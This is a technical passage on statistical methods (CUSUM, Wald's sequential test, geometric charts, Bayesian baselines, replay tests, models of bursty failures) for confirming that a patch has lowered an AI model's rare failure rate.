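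A CUSUM also estimates when the change happened. Page suggested using the last time the total was at zero before the signal. In the worked stream, that was the first failure, at request 81. A chart designed to detect a drop can only return to zero at a failure, so the possible dates are far apart when failures are rare.

Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation for binomial CUSUM*, compared Page's estimate with maximum likelihood, which chooses the date and new rate that best fit the data. They simulated batches of 50 items whose defect rate rose from 10% after batch 100, and tuned the chart to detect a rise to 13%. When the rate rose to 13%, Page's estimate had a typical error of about 6 batches, against 10 for maximum likelihood. When it rose to 30%, the typical error was about 3 batches for Page's estimate and half a batch for maximum likelihood.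 Page's estimate is too early after a large change because the total may already have been above zero by chance when the rate changed. For a rise to only 11%, both methods were typically off by more than 25 batches.

The uncertainty can be wide, as the real example from jewellery manufacturing shows. The last zero was at batch 43, the maximum likelihood estimate was batch 50, and the 95% interval for a weighted average of the two ran from batch 41 to batch 53. Those 13 batches contained 76 defective beads. At the assistant's old failure rate, 76 failures would take 7,600 requests, so an equally imprecise estimate could not tell apart two patches shipped in the same week.

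Engineers can still use a rough date to search the change log. *In-Service Data Collection*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, recommends plotting a cumulative sum without restarts and tracing each change of slope back to the programme plan. In its example, the manual attributes a burst of failures to equipment entering service at 40,000 operating hours. But its table shows 17 failures between 38,000 and 39,000 hours, when the target predicted 3, so the rise began before that equipment entered service. An operator who credits a patch with a drop in failures should likewise check that the drop didn't begin before the patch.

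### Head starts and what they cost

In 1982, J. M. Lucas and R. B. Crosier proposed starting a CUSUM above zero, usually at half the threshold, so that it would respond faster if the process had already changed. For the assistant, this head start amounts to counting 287 unobserved clean requests as evidence that the patch worked.

Successes raise the total in small steps, so it must pass the halfway mark on its way to the threshold. A head start to that mark saves the requests needed to climb there from zero, which average about 550 at the target rate and 1,360 at the old rate.

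| Starting value | ANOS if nothing changed | ANOS at the target rate | Chance of a false signal before the first return to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9,600 | 1,400 | 1.8% |
| Half the threshold | 8,200 | 850 | 20% |

The head start shortens the average wait for a true signal by 39% and the average wait for a false one by only 14%. But the last column shows that, with the head start, an unimproved assistant has a one in five chance of passing on the first attempt, and that attempt lasts only about 600 requests on average. The average wait for a false signal barely reflects this because the other four-fifths of charts return to zero and then behave as usual.

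Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, report similar averages for a chart designed to detect an increase from 1% to 2.5%. Starting the chart at half the threshold shortens the average wait for a false signal from 29,249 items to 27,880, and for a true signal from 527 to 335. Starting it one small step below the threshold shortens these waits to 11,864 and 66 items. They recommend the halfway start, which the chemical company DuPont has used in more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day.

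But these charts are designed to detect problems, so giving one a head start after a repair means assuming that the repair failed. On a chart meant to confirm a patch, it would mean assuming that the patch worked, which is what the operator is trying to find out. The confirmation test should therefore start without a head start, though one is useful afterwards.

### Confirming the drop, then watching for a relapse

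Once a drop is confirmed, the question changes to whether the failure will come back, and nobody knows when that might happen. This is the problem Page solved. The operator can therefore use the two tests in turn:

1. Before the release, write down what counts as a failure, the two rates, the threshold and a maximum number of requests, such as 5,000.
2. Start Wald's total at the first patched request, without a head start. If it reaches 3.00, the drop is confirmed. If the maximum comes first, the drop is unconfirmed and the incident stays open.
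3. After confirmation, start a CUSUM with the scores reversed, so that each failure adds 0.693 and each success subtracts 0.005. It looks for a return from 0.5% to 1%.
4. If this CUSUM signals, reopen the incident.

A patch that met its target would go unconfirmed after 5,000 requests about one time in twenty, so an unconfirmed drop doesn't prove that the patch failed. But restarting the test to confirm the patch would bring back the CUSUM's problem. Wald's test usually takes about 1,000 requests to reject an ineffective patch, so about five attempts would fit into 5,000 requests, with a combined false-signal probability of over 20%. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) list a "resetting SPRT" among the methods for monitoring patients, and restarting makes sense where monitoring never ends.

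The relapse CUSUM should restart with a failure rate chosen in advance. The data that confirmed the patch tend to understate the new rate, because the test stopped when they looked unusually good. Emura and Ho's simulations show a similar bias. When the true defect rate had risen from 10% to only 11%, the estimate at the time of the signal averaged 15%. An operator who confirmed a patch after 595 requests without a failure would estimate a failure rate of zero, and a chart based on that estimate would signal a relapse at the next failure.

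With a threshold of 2.89 and a start at zero, the relapse CUSUM needs at least five failures to signal, and five within 119 requests are enough. A head start of half the threshold reduces this to three failures within the first 128 requests. A false signal here only leads to another look at the assistant, so occasional ones are tolerable, and the ANOS is a sensible way to set how often they occur.

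The relapse chart can't replace the first test. Crowder's chart, which is designed to detect the same increase, took a median of 881 parts to signal. If an operator used only that chart and treated 881 requests without a signal as confirmation, about half of all useless patches would pass.

### Better than before, or good enough?

A test signals only when it has strong evidence against a claim, called the null hypothesis. So far, the null hypothesis has been that the assistant is no better than before and still fails on at least 1% of requests. Rejecting it shows that the failure rate fell, but the new rate may still be too high.

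The alternative is to start by assuming that the failure rate is still above the tolerable level. Suppose the operator can tolerate 0.2% and hopes that the patch achieved 0.1%. With these two rates, the same method requires 2,992 requests if none fail, or about 9,750 on average if the true rate is 0.1%. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of requests would eventually pass the original test, but it has less than a 5% chance of ever passing this one.

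The number of requests the test needs depends on the distance between the two rates as well as their size. With a tolerable level of 0.8% and a target of 0.5%, the test takes about 4,580 requests on average, more than twice as many as with a tolerable level of 1%, because closer rates are harder to tell apart.

The defence manual offers a similar choice for the target in its plots. Engineers may base the target on the contract's requirement, on predictions or previous experience, or on a combination. A requirement has the practical advantage of avoiding estimation error, because the tolerable level is a decision, whereas the operator has to estimate the old failure rate.

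When an operator is deciding whether to close an incident, the null hypothesis should usually be that the failure rate is still above the tolerable level, because closing the incident means accepting whatever failures remain. A null hypothesis of no improvement suits the decision to keep the patch or roll it back. If the tests show that the failure rate fell but not that it is tolerable, the operator should keep the patch and leave the incident open.

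## How much data is needed to confirm a drop in a rare failure?

A drop in a rare failure takes more data to confirm than a rise of the same proportion. Each extra failure is strong evidence that the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, whereas the operator sees only longer runs of successes when the rate halves.

### Why a rise is easier to see

A CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the failure rate adds 0.693 for each failure, so five failures in a row take it past a threshold of 2.89. With the same threshold, a CUSUM tuned to a halving needs at least 574 requests, because each success adds only 0.005. A success has a 99% chance at the old rate and at most a 100% chance at any other, so tuning the CUSUM to a bigger drop can't make a success add more than about 0.01. Even a CUSUM tuned to a perfect fix would need 288 requests without a failure.

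Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) measured this difference for hospital outcomes in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*. They set each chart to give a false signal about once in 14,400 patients when the event rate was 1%. The CUSUM chart then took an average of 750 patients to detect a doubling of that rate and 1,500 to detect a halving.

Two common charts could not detect the halving at all. The p-chart plots the failure rate in successive batches, here of 200 patients, and its main rule is to signal when a batch falls three standard errors from the baseline. At a rate of 1%, three standard errors below the baseline is −1.1%, so even a batch with no failures stays inside the limit. Each batch would need about 900 patients to bring the lower limit above zero. The exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent outcomes more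 weight, had the same problem. A dashboard that shows a weekly failure rate with limits of this kind may be good at detecting deterioration but unable to confirm an improvement.

The g-chart, which is meant to detect drops in the rate of rare events, plots the number of cases between one event and the next. It needed 2,400 patients to detect the halving. The chart tests each gap separately, so several fairly long gaps in a row don't produce a signal unless one of them is long enough to do so alone. It also plots a point only when the next event occurs, which takes 200 cases on average at a rate of 0.5%.

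Most of the literature is about detecting increases, but Reynolds and Stoumbos note that detecting a decrease is useful when it is important to document an improvement. In 2013, Marion Reynolds presented a method for designing Bernoulli CUSUM charts that detect decreases. Bourke says that engineers using this method must still do considerable work to find the right settings. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Lower and Two-Sided Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM Charts* (2017) adapts such charts so that surgeons can look for evidence of improved performance when some patients were at higher risk to begin with.

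### Counting successes between failures

Bourke's own answer to the design problem is a set of tables for the geometric CUSUM, which combines the g-chart's counts with Page's running total. It takes its name from the geometric distribution, which describes how many successes occur before a failure. The operator counts the successes since the last failure, X, and updates the total, G, at each failure:

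G = max(0, previous G + X − k)

The reference value, k, is the number of successes needed to offset one failure. The standard formula is

k = ln(p1 / p0) / ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1)),

which gives 137.6 for a drop from 1% to 0.5%. This is the familiar figure of about 138 clean requests per failure, so the chart is the request-by-request CUSUM in different units.

The two charts agree on the stream used earlier, which had failures after runs of 80, 150 and 300 successes. The first run is shorter than 137.6, so G stays at zero. The second raises G to 12.4 and the third raises it to 174.8. The earlier threshold of 2.89 is 574 successes in these units, so the chart signals after another 399 successes, the same point at which the request-by-request CUSUM signalled.

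Bourke uses a version of the chart that calculates, after each failure, how many successes in a row would be enough to signal a drop, and signals as soon as the current run reaches that number. The chart could instead wait for the next failure before updating G and checking the threshold, which is simple to do by hand. But a drop makes failures rarer, so that wait would grow, and if the patch had eliminated the failure completely, the chart would never signal. In simulations, not waiting for the next failure shortened the average delay by about one typical gap between failures, which is 200 requests at a failure rate of 0.5%.

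Some researchers have published claims that the geometric chart is better, although the two charts are equivalent. Saccucci and colleagues trace the mistake to the starting values. In charts designed to detect a rise, a geometric CUSUM that starts at zero corresponds to a request-by-request CUSUM with a small head start. In their example, the average wait for a false signal was 29,149 items for the geometric chart and 29,249 for the request-by-request chart. The difference is exactly 100 items, the average gap between failures at the baseline rate of 1%. Chang and Gan proved the equivalence but still called the geometric chart more sensitive in the same paper, because they started both charts at zero.

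### The delay for each baseline and size of drop

Bourke calculated settings for 810 charts. They cover 27 baseline rates from 20% down to 0.1%, six frequencies of false signals, and drops to two thirds, a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the baseline.

The tables give waiting times as the average number of failures before a signal. Dividing by the failure rate converts this to requests. For example, for a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the chart signals after an average of 5.78 failures, or 5.78 / 0.005 ≈ 1,160 requests. The figures below are for charts that average 100 failures between false signals.

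| New rate, as a share of the baseline | Failures before the signal | Requests, from 10% | Requests, from 1% | Requests, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | about 12 | 180 | 1,870 | 18,800 |
| Half | about 6 | 110 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
| One third | about 2.5 | 73 | 770 | 7,700 |
| One quarter | about 1.6 | 61 | 640 | 6,400 |
| One fifth | about 1.1 | 55 | 570 | 5,750 |
| No change (false signal) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

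Each row has nearly the same number of failures at every baseline. If failures become ten times rarer, the gaps between them become ten times longer but vary in the same proportions. If k and the threshold are also multiplied by ten, the chart behaves almost identically but takes ten times as many requests. Bourke used this scaling to extend the tables to a baseline of 0.01%. In 25 million simulated runs, the resulting chart averaged 99.8 failures between false signals, against a target of 100.

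Whether these delays are practical depends on how many requests the operator can check. At 100 checks a week, confirming a halving from 1% takes about 12 weeks, and confirming a halving from 0.1% takes more than two years. An automatic judge that checks every request on a busy service could do enough checks for either in a day. If the operator checks only every tenth request, the number of checks in the table stays the same, but reaching it takes ten times as much traffic.

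Larger drops take less time to detect, but the time saved diminishes as the drop grows, because even a nearly perfect assistant can add evidence only one success at a time. A drop to a fifth of the baseline takes about half as long to detect as a drop to half the baseline.

Making false signals rarer adds comparatively little delay in detecting a real drop. When the failure rate halves from 1%, a chart with 2,500 requests between false signals takes about 580 requests to signal the drop. Increasing the interval twentyfold, to 50,000 requests, lengthens the delay to about 2,010 requests, or three and a half times as many.

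These delays depend on where the chart's total stands when the drop occurs. Bourke uses a steady-state evaluation, which assumes that the chart has been running for a long time at the baseline rate and that the drop comes at a random moment. By then, recent successes have usually lifted the total above zero. If an operator instead starts the same chart at zero on the day of the patch, it needs about 1,500 requests on average to signal the halving, rather than 1,160, because successes from before the patch don't count toward the total.

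The assumption also changes which k gives the shortest delay. In all 810 designs, Bourke found that this k is smaller than the standard formula's, for example 123 instead of 137.6 for the halving from 1%. This is consistent with Moustakides's proof that the standard scores are best in the worst case, which is a start at zero. The improvement for this halving is only about 1.6%, so an operator loses little by keeping the standard scores.

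### Tuning to the wrong size of drop

Nobody knows beforehand how well a patch will work, so a chart may be tuned to the wrong drop in the failure rate. Bourke measured the delay this adds by comparing ten charts, each tuned to a different drop. All ten had a baseline of 1% and about 5,000 requests between false signals. The table shows how much longer four of them took to signal than the fastest of the ten.

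| Actual new rate | Tuned to 0.67% | Tuned to 0.5% | Tuned to 0.33% | Tuned to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.67% | 0% | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.33% | 11% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 21% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 14% | 5% | 1% |

A chart tuned to a halving of the failure rate is never more than 14% slower than the best chart for the actual drop, even if the patch cuts the rate by 90%. Bourke recommends tuning towards the smaller drops in the range of interest. When the rate falls to between a half and a fifth of the baseline, the chart tuned to a third of the baseline does best overall.

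The table can make small drops look easier to confirm than they are, because it compares the charts only with each other. If the patch lowers the rate to 0.8%, the chart tuned to a halving takes about 2,600 requests to signal when it starts at zero. If the patch does nothing, the same chart signals after about 5,600 requests. A signal is therefore poor evidence of such a small improvement, and choosing the ideal chart wouldn't help much.

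Wald's test works less well when tuned to the wrong rate, because its total never restarts and may not recover from a long downward drift. An operator who would be satisfied with a drop to 0.7% should therefore plan for that rate and accept a longer test, rather than tune the test to 0.5%.

Tuning a chart to a very small drop is also risky, because the chart then depends on a very accurate baseline, which operators of real systems seldom have. In Bourke's comparison, the chart tuned to 0.67% has k = 102, so its total drifts upward whenever the failure rate is below about 0.97%.

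### When the baseline is only an estimate

Bourke's example is a factory with three years of stable production. An AI operator is more likely to have a few thousand checked requests from before the patch. If 20 of 2,000 failed, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The estimate may also be too high if those requests came from a period of unusually frequent failures that prompted the patch.

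An overestimated baseline makes an ineffective patch look effective. The next table gives the ANOS for the CUSUM that starts at zero and has a threshold of 2.89, when the recorded baseline is 1% but the true baseline may differ.

| True old rate | ANOS if the patch did nothing | ANOS if the patch halved the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0.8% | 3,800 | 1,100 |
| 1.0% | 9,600 | 1,400 |
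| 1.2% | 28,000 | 1,800 |
| 1.5% | 160,000 | 3,100 |

Every rate in the table is compatible with 20 failures in 2,000 requests, yet the average wait for a false signal varies almost ninetyfold across them, far more than the wait for a true signal. Underestimating the baseline mostly delays confirmation of a real drop, while overestimating it can lead the operator to close an incident that is still going on.

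Wald's test has the same weakness. Without a lower threshold, it has at most a 5% chance of ever confirming an ineffective patch if the old failure rate really was 1%. That chance rises to about 14% if the old rate was really 0.9%, and 40% if it was 0.8%. Below about 0.72%, the total drifts upward and the test is certain to confirm the ineffective patch eventually. Averaged over all the old rates that are plausible given 20 failures in 2,000 requests, the chance of a false confirmation is roughly 20%. With 100 failures in 10,000 requests, it would be about 8%.

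Operators can often get this extra baseline data without waiting, because the old version's requests may still be in the logs. They can judge a larger random sample of those requests after the patch has shipped, using the same definition of failure. The precision of the baseline estimate depends on the number of failures, so a failure rate of 0.1% needs ten times as many requests as a rate of 1%.

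Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, studied this problem for charts that detect a rise. They examined how much the ANOS would vary between practitioners who each estimated the baseline from their own sample. They concluded that an accurate estimate may need an unrealistically large sample when failures are rare. They also found that estimation errors affected the Bernoulli CUSUM more than a simpler chart that judges each gap between failures separately. A wrong baseline puts an error into every score, and a CUSUM adds up these scores over a long stream.

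They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with what practitioners already know. The operator can express this knowledge as imaginary earlier data. Suppose the operator treats experience with similar assistants as 10 failures in 1,000 requests, and a new sample of 300 requests has no failures. The sample alone gives a baseline of zero, from which no drop is possible. The combined estimate is 10 / 1,300, or about 0.77%. If the sample had contained 6 failures, the combined estimate would be 16 / 1,300, or about 1.2%, which is between the 1% from earlier experience and the sample's 2%.

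Prior knowledge from similar assistants makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it has to be relevant. If those assistants failed more often than this one, they would raise the estimated baseline and make a false confirmation more likely. A single Bayesian estimate also leaves out the remaining uncertainty, which the operator still has to allow for in the test.

One way to allow for error in the estimated baseline is to make the test stricter. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) criticises the common practice of treating the estimated baseline as the true one. It proposes using the bootstrap, which generates many artificial samples from the real one to see how much an estimate could vary. The operator then chooses a threshold that gives acceptable performance for most of these possible errors, not only on average. This guarantee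 matters most when several charts share one baseline. An operator who tests five successive patches against the same overestimated rate could falsely confirm all five.

A simpler precaution is to use a low estimate of the baseline. With 20 failures in 2,000 requests, the operator can be more than 90% confident that the old rate was above 0.7%. But with a baseline of 0.7% and the target still at 0.5%, Wald's test without a lower threshold needs about 9,400 requests on average, compared with 1,940 for a baseline of 1%. Checking more of the old logs is usually a better use of effort.

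### Comparing the old and new versions directly

The operator can also avoid choosing a baseline rate by comparing the failures before and after the patch. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, calculates how likely each division of the failures between the two periods would be if the patch had made no difference.

Suppose there were 20 failures in 2,000 requests before the patch and 10 in 2,000 afterwards. If the failure rate didn't change, each of the 30 failures was equally likely to come from either period, and the chance that 10 or fewer would come from the second is about 5%. A result that matches the hoped-for halving is therefore only just significant at the usual 5% level. If the operator knew that the old rate was exactly 1%, the chance of 10 or fewer failures after an ineffective patch would be only about 1%.

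More data from the old version recovers most of this difference. With 100 failures in 10,000 requests before the patch, the probability falls to 1.7%. Collecting even more data from the old version helps little beyond that, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of failures since the patch. These probabilities apply to a single planned comparison, so an operator who repeats the test every day needs a sequential test.

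Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, built a sequential version of Fisher's test for changes whose date is unknown. After each observation, their chart splits the stream at every possible point, applies Fisher's test to each split, and signals if the strongest result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by simulating a million streams. They set the chart up for rises, but it can also detect drops. In their simulations, it performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given both failure rates.

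The chart gave fewer false signals than intended when failures were rare. Ross and colleagues designed it to average 500 observations between false signals, but at a failure rate of 1% the average was about 1,000. Even 1,000 is far too short an average for the assistant, which would fail only about ten times in that many requests.

A chart that estimates its baseline as it runs also needs data from the old version. If the operator starts it when the patch ships, every observation comes from the patched assistant, and there is no earlier rate to compare with. The chart has to start well before the patch or begin with logged requests from before it. When the patch date is known, comparing failure rates before and after that date makes better use of the data than searching every possible change point.

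### Getting more evidence from each check

When failures are too rare in live traffic, the operator can concentrate on the kinds of request where they are more common. Suppose the assistant invents documents only when users ask for sources, which they do in one request in ten. An overall failure rate of 1% is then a rate of 10% among those requests. According to Bourke's tables, detecting a halving takes about 110 checks when the starting rate is 10%, compared with 1,160 when it is 1%. The operator still has to wait for about the same amount of traffic, because only a tenth of it is relevant, but has far fewer responses to judge. This works only if failures don't occur in other requests, so the operator still needs to check a small random sample of those.

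Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring a continuous variable when failures are too rare to count. For the assistant, this might be a score for how well the retrieved documents support each answer. If the scores follow a bell curve and the patch raises their average by a quarter of a standard deviation, the equivalent of Wald's test needs only about 96 requests on average. But this confirms only that the score improved. A patch could make good answers slightly better and leave the worst ones unchanged, so the operator also needs evidence that the score predicts failures.

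Replaying prompts that used to fail is often the quickest test. Suppose the operator has 40 prompts that each failed once in live traffic. The assistant's answers vary from run to run, so the old version won't fail on every prompt again. If it fails on 30% of replays and the patched version fails on 15%, Wald's test with a baseline of 30% needs about 50 replays on average. With live traffic, confirming that the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,940 requests.

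The operator has to replay the prompts on both versions. In this example, a patch that did nothing would still pass 28 of the 40 prompts on the first attempt, because the old version would have passed them too. An operator who replays them only on the patched version could report that the patch fixed 70% of known failures. Running each prompt several times gives a better estimate of how often it fails, but 200 replays of 40 prompts are not 200 independent prompts. For an agent, the replay must also reproduce the tools' responses.

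If the replayed prompts represent the kinds of request that cause 30% of all failures, eliminating all of those failures lowers the overall rate only from 1% to 0.7%. If the developers trained the model on these exact prompts, the failure rate in live use may hardly change.

The operator can use the logged failures to estimate how much the collection is missing, with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind as the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared only once. If the operator sorts the 40 failures by cause and finds that 24 have a cause that no other failure shares, then about 24/40, or 60%, of the old version's future failures would come from causes not yet in the collection. The estimate depends on how finely the operator divides the causes, but a high figure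 is a reason not to rely on replay.

Replaying old failures also can't detect new ones. A patch might halve the original failures but cause the assistant to fail on 0.5% of the requests it used to handle correctly. The overall rate would still be about 1%, while the replay would show a clear improvement. The operator can replay old successes as well, but by the rule of three, ruling out a new failure rate of 0.5% would take about 600 replays without a failure. These would have to be a random sample of past successes, not a set of favourite test prompts.

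## What happens when failures come in bursts?

So far, we have assumed that one failure does not make another more likely. If failures come in bursts instead, the same overall failure rate leaves longer stretches without failures. Every test for a drop in the failure rate treats these stretches as evidence that the patch worked, so bursts lead it to confirm useless patches too often.

### Where bursts come from

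Some faults switch on and off. A bad server or an overloaded search tool may cause failures for a day and then none for a week. One such fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Intermittent faults are common in large computer systems. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) covers more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft and finds about five with intermittent effects for every nine with persistent effects.

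Requests made while a fault is active share that cause, so they fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) examined 810 software tests that fail intermittently and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs. The average cluster had 13.5 tests. The main causes were network trouble and unstable external services, which can also affect an agent that calls outside tools.

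A single user or agent session can also produce many failures. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new one. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for newer assistants. But failures can still cluster within a session because its requests share a user, a topic and often a difficult document.

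On a busy service, other users' requests arrive between the failures in a single session. Consecutive outcomes may then look independent even when a few sessions produced most of the failures. The operator can only see this by logging which session each request came from.

Failure rates may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20% of the variation in the averaged scores and moved them by up to 14% of the full scale. The study covered only one task and one model, and the swing is no larger than the random variation expected among a few averages of ten answers. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as a cause but did not measure it. Anthropic told users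 that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

Service incidents show a clearer pattern over time. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrated on weekdays and in working hours. Weekly incident counts were correlated with counts up to 12 weeks earlier at OpenAI and up to 7 weeks earlier at Anthropic. Some of that correlation may only reflect growth, since ChatGPT had more frequent incidents as its traffic rose.

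When the failure rate follows a daily cycle, a test's result can depend on the time of day it starts. Suppose the assistant fails on 1.5% of requests by day and 0.5% by night, with 5,000 requests in each half, so the overall rate is 1%. Suppose also that the patch does nothing. If the operator runs Wald's test with no lower threshold and starts it at nightfall, the test has about a 95% chance of wrongly confirming the patch before morning. If the operator starts it in the morning, the total falls by about 27 before night and will almost certainly never recover. Comparing whole weeks, or using a separate baseline for each part of the day, removes most of this problem.

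Finally, the failure rate may vary without any pattern as documents or the mix of requests change. Outcomes from the same week are then alike because they share that week's rate, and weekly failure counts vary more than they would if requests were independent. Statisticians call this overdispersion.

### A two-state model

The simplest model of bursts lets each outcome depend on the one before it. Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, describe it with two numbers, the failure rate p and the autocorrelation ρ (rho), which is the correlation between successive outcomes:

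- chance of a failure after a success: p(1 − ρ)
- chance of a failure after a failure: p + ρ(1 − p)

If ρ is zero, a request fails with probability p whether the previous one succeeded or failed, so the requests are independent. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.50, the overall failure rate is still 1%, but a request fails 0.5% of the time after a success and 50.5% of the time after a failure. Failures then come in bursts of about two, and the runs of successes between bursts average 200 requests instead of 100.

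Mousavi and Reynolds computed how bursts affect a Bernoulli CUSUM that assumes independence. Their chart is designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2.5%. If requests are independent, it averages 29,249 requests between false signals. That average falls to 12,661 at ρ = 0.10 and to 2,271 at ρ = 0.50. Six failures in a row are enough to trigger the chart, and at ρ = 0.50 about 3% of bursts contain at least six.

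Grouping requests into blocks doesn't by itself prevent the extra false signals. On a chart that counted failures in blocks of 100, the number of requests between false signals fell from 29,135 to 1,925 at ρ = 0.50, because the threshold was still set as if requests within each block were independent.

They studied only charts for detecting increases. Long clean stretches, rather than bursts, can falsely trigger a chart for detecting a drop. The CUSUM with a threshold of 2.89 signals after 574 clean requests in a row. Starting from a success, an unimproved assistant has a 0.3% chance of such a run if requests are independent (0.99^574) and a 5.6% chance at ρ = 0.50 (0.995^574).

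The same kind of calculation gives the effect of bursts on both of the assistant's tests when the patch did nothing. The last column is for Wald's test without a lower threshold, which should confirm a useless patch at most 5% of the time.

| ρ | Average clean stretch | Chance that the next 574 are clean | CUSUM: requests to a false signal | Wald: chance of ever confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
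| 0 | 100 | 0.3% | 9,600 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 111 | 0.6% | 6,900 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 5.6% | 2,100 | 33% |

Mild autocorrelation affects this test less than it affected the chart for detecting a rise. At ρ = 0.10, the wait for a false signal shrinks by about 28%, compared with 57% for Mousavi and Reynolds's chart, because runs without failures get only slightly longer. At ρ = 0.50, one in three useless patches would pass. The rate of false confirmations grows by a larger factor in stricter tests. A threshold of ln 100, which should limit false confirmations to 1%, would allow about 19%.

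### A fault that is active one day in ten

In the two-state model, dependence fades within a few requests, but an on-off fault can last much longer. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of being active each day, independently of other days. When it is active, 10% of requests fail, and otherwise none do, so the overall failure rate is again 1%.

If the patch fixed nothing and each day still has a 90% chance of being clean, a clean week will occur 48% of the time (0.9^7). An operator who initially gave even odds to a complete fix and no fix would be only 68% sure of a complete fix after a clean week. Without a fix, the chance of seeing only clean days falls below 5% after 29 days.

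When failures come in bursts, sending more requests each day adds little evidence that the patch worked. At 1,000 requests a day, a week without failures is 7,000 successes in a row. If requests failed independently 1% of the time, that would happen less than once in a billion billion billion weeks. But the week provides only seven checks of whether the fault was active, one per day, and 30 requests a day would already reveal an active fault 96% of the time.

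On this stream, Wald's test without a lower threshold passes a useless patch at least 90% of the time. It confirms a patch after 595 clean requests, so at 1,000 requests a day, a clean first day is enough for the patch to pass.

An operator who checked for autocorrelation in the usual way might not notice the danger. The correlation between neighbouring requests in this example is only about 0.09, which would be nearly harmless under the two-state model. But here the correlation does not fade within a day, so two requests that are 500 apart are as strongly correlated as two neighbours.

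Real faults often stay active or dormant for several days at a time. In every case in the next table, the fault is active on one day in ten overall, and the count begins the day after a day when the fault was dormant.

| Average active spell | Average dormant spell | Chance of 7 clean days without a fix | Clean days needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 days | 10 days | 48% | 29 |
| 3 days | 27 days | 77% | 80 |
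| 10 days | 90 days | 92% | 269 |

By the rule of three, applied to days, confirming the patch takes about three times the average dormant spell. More traffic doesn't shorten the wait, so a service with a million requests a day needs as many days without a failure as one with a thousand.

The average wait for a false signal also stops being a useful measure. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* notes that this average describes a test well only if a false signal is about equally likely at every moment. With this fault, a false signal is almost certain within a dormant day but almost impossible during an active one. The paper recommends limiting the chance of a false signal within any window of a chosen length, given that none has come before the window starts. Here, the window has to cover many days.

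### Correcting for short bursts

When dependence fades within a few requests, the operator can build it into the scores. Mousavi and Reynolds did this for rises by replacing the usual log-likelihood ratio with one that takes the previous outcome into account. Fatemi Ghomi and Sogandi (2018), in *A two-sided Bernoulli-based CUSUM control chart with autocorrelated observations*, give the corresponding scores for a drop. For the assistant at ρ = 0.50 they are:

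- success after a success: +0.0025
- success after a failure: +0.0050
- failure after a success: −0.693
- failure after a failure: −0.0050

The first failure in a burst counts in full, but later ones count for almost nothing because a burst, once begun, would probably continue at either failure rate. Most successes count half as much as before, so a CUSUM starting from zero needs about 1,150 requests without a failure to signal, instead of 574.

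Fatemi Ghomi and Sogandi's printed rule keeps the running total from rising above zero, so with these scores the total would accumulate failures. The operator needs Page's original rule instead. Fatemi Ghomi and Sogandi report results only for rises in the failure rate, so their table offers no evidence of how the chart performs when the rate drops.

Corrected scores detect a rise in the failure rate moderately faster than ordinary scores. Mousavi and Reynolds set both kinds of CUSUM to about 16,800 requests between false signals at ρ = 0.20. When the rate rose from 1% to 2%, the CUSUM with ordinary scores took an average of 1,115 requests to signal, and the one with corrected scores took 897.

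The operator must estimate ρ from data collected before the patch. Fatemi Ghomi and Sogandi estimate it by counting how often each outcome follows a success and how often it follows a failure. If 50 of 100 failures in 10,000 requests came directly after another failure, ρ is about 0.50. Small samples are much less informative. With only 20 failures and a true ρ of 0.10, the operator has a 10% chance of seeing no failure directly follow another, and so no sign of bursts.

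Simpler corrections include counting each burst as one event, raising the threshold until simulations show few enough false signals, and checking only every tenth request. Mousavi and Reynolds mention earlier charts that used the last idea, with samples taken far enough apart to be nearly independent. At ρ = 0.50, the correlation between requests ten apart is only 0.001.

The following figures compare these options for Wald's test without a lower threshold, at ρ = 0.50. The last two columns are for a patch that halves the failure rate by making bursts half as frequent.

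| Method | Chance of confirming a useless patch | Average checks to confirm a halving | Traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the dependence | 33% | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| Scores based on the two-state model | 5% | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Count bursts instead of failures | 5% | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Ordinary scores, threshold raised from 3.0 to 8.2 | 5% | 5,300 | 5,300 |
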